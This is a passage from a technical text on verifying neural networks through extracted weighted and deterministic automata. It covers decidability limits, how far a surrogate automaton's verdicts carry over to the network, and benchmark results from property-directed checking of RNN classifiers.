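3. Stop when nothing new appears, which happens after at most n₁ + n₂ vectors. The two WFAs are equivalent exactly if every kept vector gives zero when multiplied by the end vector.

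The test takes a number of operations proportional to |Σ|(n₁ + n₂)³. If the WFAs differ, it returns a string of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 symbols to which they assign different values. The idea dates to Schützenberger's 1961 work, and Tzeng published an explicit polynomial-time algorithm in 1992. The two WFAs given earlier for the coin-tossing process have two states each, so comparing their values on ε, a, aa and aaa is enough to prove that they agree on every string.

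The same method can decide whether a WFA gives any forbidden string a non-zero value. The auditor multiplies the WFA by a DFA for the forbidden strings and tests whether the product is zero everywhere. However, truncation and rounding leave small errors in an extracted WFA, so forbidden strings rarely have a value of exactly zero. It would be more useful to test whether any forbidden string's value exceeds a threshold, but no algorithm can decide that in general.

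The undecidability proof concerns probabilistic automata, a type of WFA that moves between states at random as it reads a string. The string's value is the probability that the automaton ends in an accepting state. Paz, and later Madani, Hanks and Condon, showed that it is undecidable whether any string has a value above 1/2. Daviaud, Jurdziński and colleagues (2018), in *When are Emptiness and Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?*, note that the approximate version is also undecidable. No algorithm can always tell whether some string has a value above 1/2 + ε or every string has a value of at most 1/2, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true.

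This result also limits what an auditor can learn from the HMMs used for controlled generation. We can turn any probabilistic automaton into an HMM. At each step, with probability 0.9, the HMM prints a uniformly random letter and changes state as the automaton would on reading that letter. Otherwise it prints a final token, "bad" if the current state is accepting and "good" if not. After a prefix w, the probability that the next token is "bad" is 0.1 times the automaton's value for w. An algorithm that could always decide whether some prefix makes "bad" more likely than 5% would therefore solve the threshold problem.

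An auditor can calculate how often an HMM produces a forbidden token on average, but cannot always find out whether some prompt makes the token likely. Limiting prompt length makes the question decidable, though the auditor may have to try every prompt up to that length. For a PDFA, checking each reachable state is enough.

Daviaud and colleagues also studied which restrictions make the threshold problem decidable. It is decidable if no string has more than a fixed number of accepting paths, but undecidable if that number can grow in proportion to the string's length. If the number grows at most polynomially, the version with a gap is decidable, because paths with many random choices contribute so little that an algorithm can ignore them. These results do not help with a typical spectral WFA, because almost all its weights are non-zero, so the number of paths grows exponentially, and some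 weights may be negative.

No algorithm can decide whether a given WFA defines a probability distribution, although one can check in polynomial time whether its values add up to 1. Denis and Esposito proved both results. They also showed that no algorithm can list WFAs that all define probability distributions and together cover every distribution that WFAs with rational weights can define. Any machine-checkable format that guarantees a WFA defines a distribution must therefore exclude some of these distributions.

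| Question | DFA | PDFA | WFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two machines agree on every string? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Does any forbidden string have a non-zero value? | Search the product | Search the product | Polynomial time |
| How likely is a forbidden string overall? | Not applicable | Linear equations | Linear equations, if the WFA is a valid distribution |
| Does some prefix make a forbidden token likelier than a threshold? | Not applicable | Check each reachable state | Undecidable |
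| Is the machine a valid probability distribution? | Not applicable | Check each state | Undecidable |

More expressive surrogates are harder to check. The same is true of the networks themselves, since checking even an idealised transformer directly can be EXPSPACE-complete.

### Which verdicts carry over

An auditor can confirm a violation found on the automaton by running the network on the same string. Weiss and colleagues confirmed the invalid email addresses this way, and Bhattamishra and colleagues confirmed the Parity errors. For a language model, the auditor can add up the probabilities that the model assigns to each forbidden string found using the automaton. The total is a lower bound on how often the model produces forbidden strings, no matter how inaccurate the automaton is.

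If the automaton has no violations, the auditor can conclude much less. The total variation distance limits only the absolute difference between the two models' probabilities for an event. If the automaton gives a forbidden event a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the total variation distance is at most 0.01, the network's probability could be as high as 0.010001. For a service that produces a million outputs a day, the automaton predicts one forbidden output a day, but the bound allows about 10,000. The bound is more informative about common events. If the PDFA above were this close to a network, the network would produce bb in 11% to 13% of its strings.

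For rare events, testing the network directly is usually easier. If 300 independent outputs contain no violation, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the network's violation rate is below 1%, which is about as strong as the bound from the automaton. A bound on the distance covers every event, including properties that the auditor thinks of later, but certifying it can take a very large number of samples, as with the test that Agarwal and colleagues propose.

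A limit on relative error would work better for rare events. If the network's probability for every token after every prefix were at most 1.01 times the automaton's, a string of 100 tokens could be at most about 2.7 times as likely under the network as under the automaton. A forbidden event with probability 10⁻⁶ in the automaton would then have probability at most about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ in the network. But sampling cannot establish a limit that must hold after every prefix.

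For a classifier, a proof that the automaton has no violations can carry over to the network even if the automaton accepts some strings that the network rejects. As long as the automaton also accepts every string that the network accepts, the network has no violations. The extra strings can only cause false alarms, which the auditor can detect by running the network on them. But proving that the automaton accepts everything the network accepts is generally infeasible, so in practice auditors rely on sampling here too.

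### Checking the property during extraction

Extracting an accurate automaton before checking it can waste effort on behaviour irrelevant to the property. Black-box checking, a method from software testing, combines the two steps. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) describes how the method learns an automaton, searches it for a string that violates the property, and runs any such string on the real system. If the system does not behave as the automaton predicted, the string is a counterexample that is used to improve the automaton.

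*Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to RNN classifiers. The property is a DFA that accepts every permitted string, so a violation is a string that the network accepts and the property rejects. The property can be much simpler than the task. For a network that recognises XML documents, for example, the property might require only that every opening tag has a matching closing tag later.

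1. Let L* propose a DFA for the network.
2. Search the product of this DFA and the property for a violation.
3. If there is one, run the network on it. If the network accepts the string, report the violation. Otherwise, give the string to L* as a counterexample and return to step 1.
4. If there is none, test random strings for any that the network accepts and the DFA rejects. If the test finds one, give it to L* and return to step 1. Otherwise, report that the network satisfies the property.

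Every violation the method reports is real. If it reports that the network satisfies the property, then with probability at least 1 − γ, less than a fraction ε of strings from the test distribution violate it. Random testing of the network gives the same kind of guarantee, so the method's possible advantages are speed and more informative violations.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three approaches on 30 networks trained on random DFAs with up to 30 states and five symbols. They made 138 properties by altering the original DFAs and limited each run to ten minutes.

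| Method | Average time | Violations found | Average length of violation | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract first, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method did far better than extracting first, and its final DFAs averaged 26 states, compared with 319. The comparison with random testing is less clear, because random testing found 13 more violations and was slower partly because of how the researchers set it up. With ε and γ both at 0.0005, their formula for random testing requires about 16.6 million strings to conclude that a network satisfies a property. The other methods use a more efficient formula that starts at about 17,000 strings. If all 16 random-testing runs that found nothing reached the time limit, they account for about 70 of the 92 seconds.

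The choice of test strings in step 4 also affected how many violations were found. In a separate comparison with a five-minute limit, the property-directed method found 109 violations when it generated test strings from the current DFA, 94 when it chose them at random, and 30 when it searched for strings near the network's decision boundary.

The automaton can also show that a violation belongs to a larger pattern. One network wrongly accepted abcee, and in the extracted DFA the string abce formed a loop. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 strings. They found patterns of this kind for 81 of the 109 violations. Such a pattern is more useful to a developer than a single random string of 111 symbols because it suggests what the network has learned incorrectly.

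On a more realistic task, the property-directed method was hardly faster than random testing. Seven networks had learned to recognise chains of contact between people, such as those along which a disease could spread. The property was that each person in a chain had met the next at some time. Both methods found a violation in every network, taking an average of 0.41 seconds with the property-directed method and 0.48 with random testing, while extracting an automaton first took 656 seconds. The property-directed method always found violating chains of two people. Those from random testing averaged about 13 people, mostly because one had 71.

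### Learning only the violations

In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) use L* to learn the set of violations directly, without extracting an automaton for the network. To answer a membership query, they run the network on the string, check the string against the property, and return "yes" only if the network accepts it and the property forbids it.

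If the final DFA accepts any string, the network has a violation, because L* creates an accepting state only after a query has returned "yes". The DFA then approximately describes the network's errors. If the DFA accepts nothing and passes the random test, violations make up at most a fraction ε of the test distribution, with confidence 1 − δ.

This method works with any property that a program can check on one string at a time. For example, Mayr and colleagues checked whether a network accepted only correctly nested brackets. This check could be impossible on a DFA extracted from the network, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a context-free grammar generates every string a DFA accepts.

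The table gives results from four of their case studies. The times are averages over five runs, and the ranges cover different values of ε and δ.

| Network and property | First violation | Whole check | Extracting a DFA of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: no braking without accelerating since the last brake | None found | 0.004–0.5 s | 68 s to over 200 s |
| Online shop: no purchase with an empty cart | 0.7–3.9 s | 103–191 s | 8–36 s |
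| Online shop: no two purchase clicks in a row | 37–81 s | 148–428 s | 8–36 s |
| Server logs: flag every log with an unfamiliar message type | 1.3–5.6 s | 456–555 s | Not reported |
| DNA: correctly identify a type of promoter sequence | None found | 5–868 s | Did not finish |

The cruise-control network shows why an auditor should confirm violations on the network itself. Five of the DFAs extracted from it violated the property, but the network rejected every violating string that the search produced. Mayr and colleagues then generated 2 million more strings for each of these DFAs and still found no real violation. An auditor who trusted the DFAs would have reported a fault without evidence.

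For the online shop, the researchers had deliberately added forbidden sequences to the training data. The network scored 100% on 16,000 test strings, but the method found both faults. The DFA of violations for the first property also suggested a cause, since the network allowed a purchase with an empty cart whenever the user had just viewed the list of products. But learning this DFA took longer than extracting one for the whole network. Learning only the violations saves time mainly when there are few or no violations.

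The server-log network was meant to detect anomalies. Thirteen of the 29 message types never appeared in its training data, which consisted only of normal logs, so it should have flagged any log containing one of them. On a test set of 33,600 logs, it never classified an anomalous log as normal. The method still found logs that the network classified as normal even though they contained unfamiliar message types. In some of these, the unfamiliar message was one of the first two in the log.

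Finding no violation is weaker evidence than finding one. If the initial queries reveal none, L* proposes a DFA that rejects every string, and the equivalence test then amounts to random testing of the network. The DNA result was based on 600 to about 106,000 test strings, depending on the settings. The method succeeded where extraction failed because it did not have to model the network's normal behaviour, but it offers no more assurance than testing the same strings directly.

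Repeated runs can also disagree. Mayr and colleagues checked a network that had scored 99.6% on strings with two types of bracket, so it was known to make mistakes. They ran the method five times at each of three settings and report that one of the five runs at each setting found a violation. Some of the other runs reached the five-minute limit.

The method can also compare two networks if the auditor defines a violation as any string on which they disagree. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on a Tomita grammar and another on only part of the same language. Both passed a check that they accepted no strings outside the grammar, but the direct comparison showed that they differed, and the second network rejected the empty string. An auditor could use this to look for changes between two versions of a classifier without first specifying what either should do.
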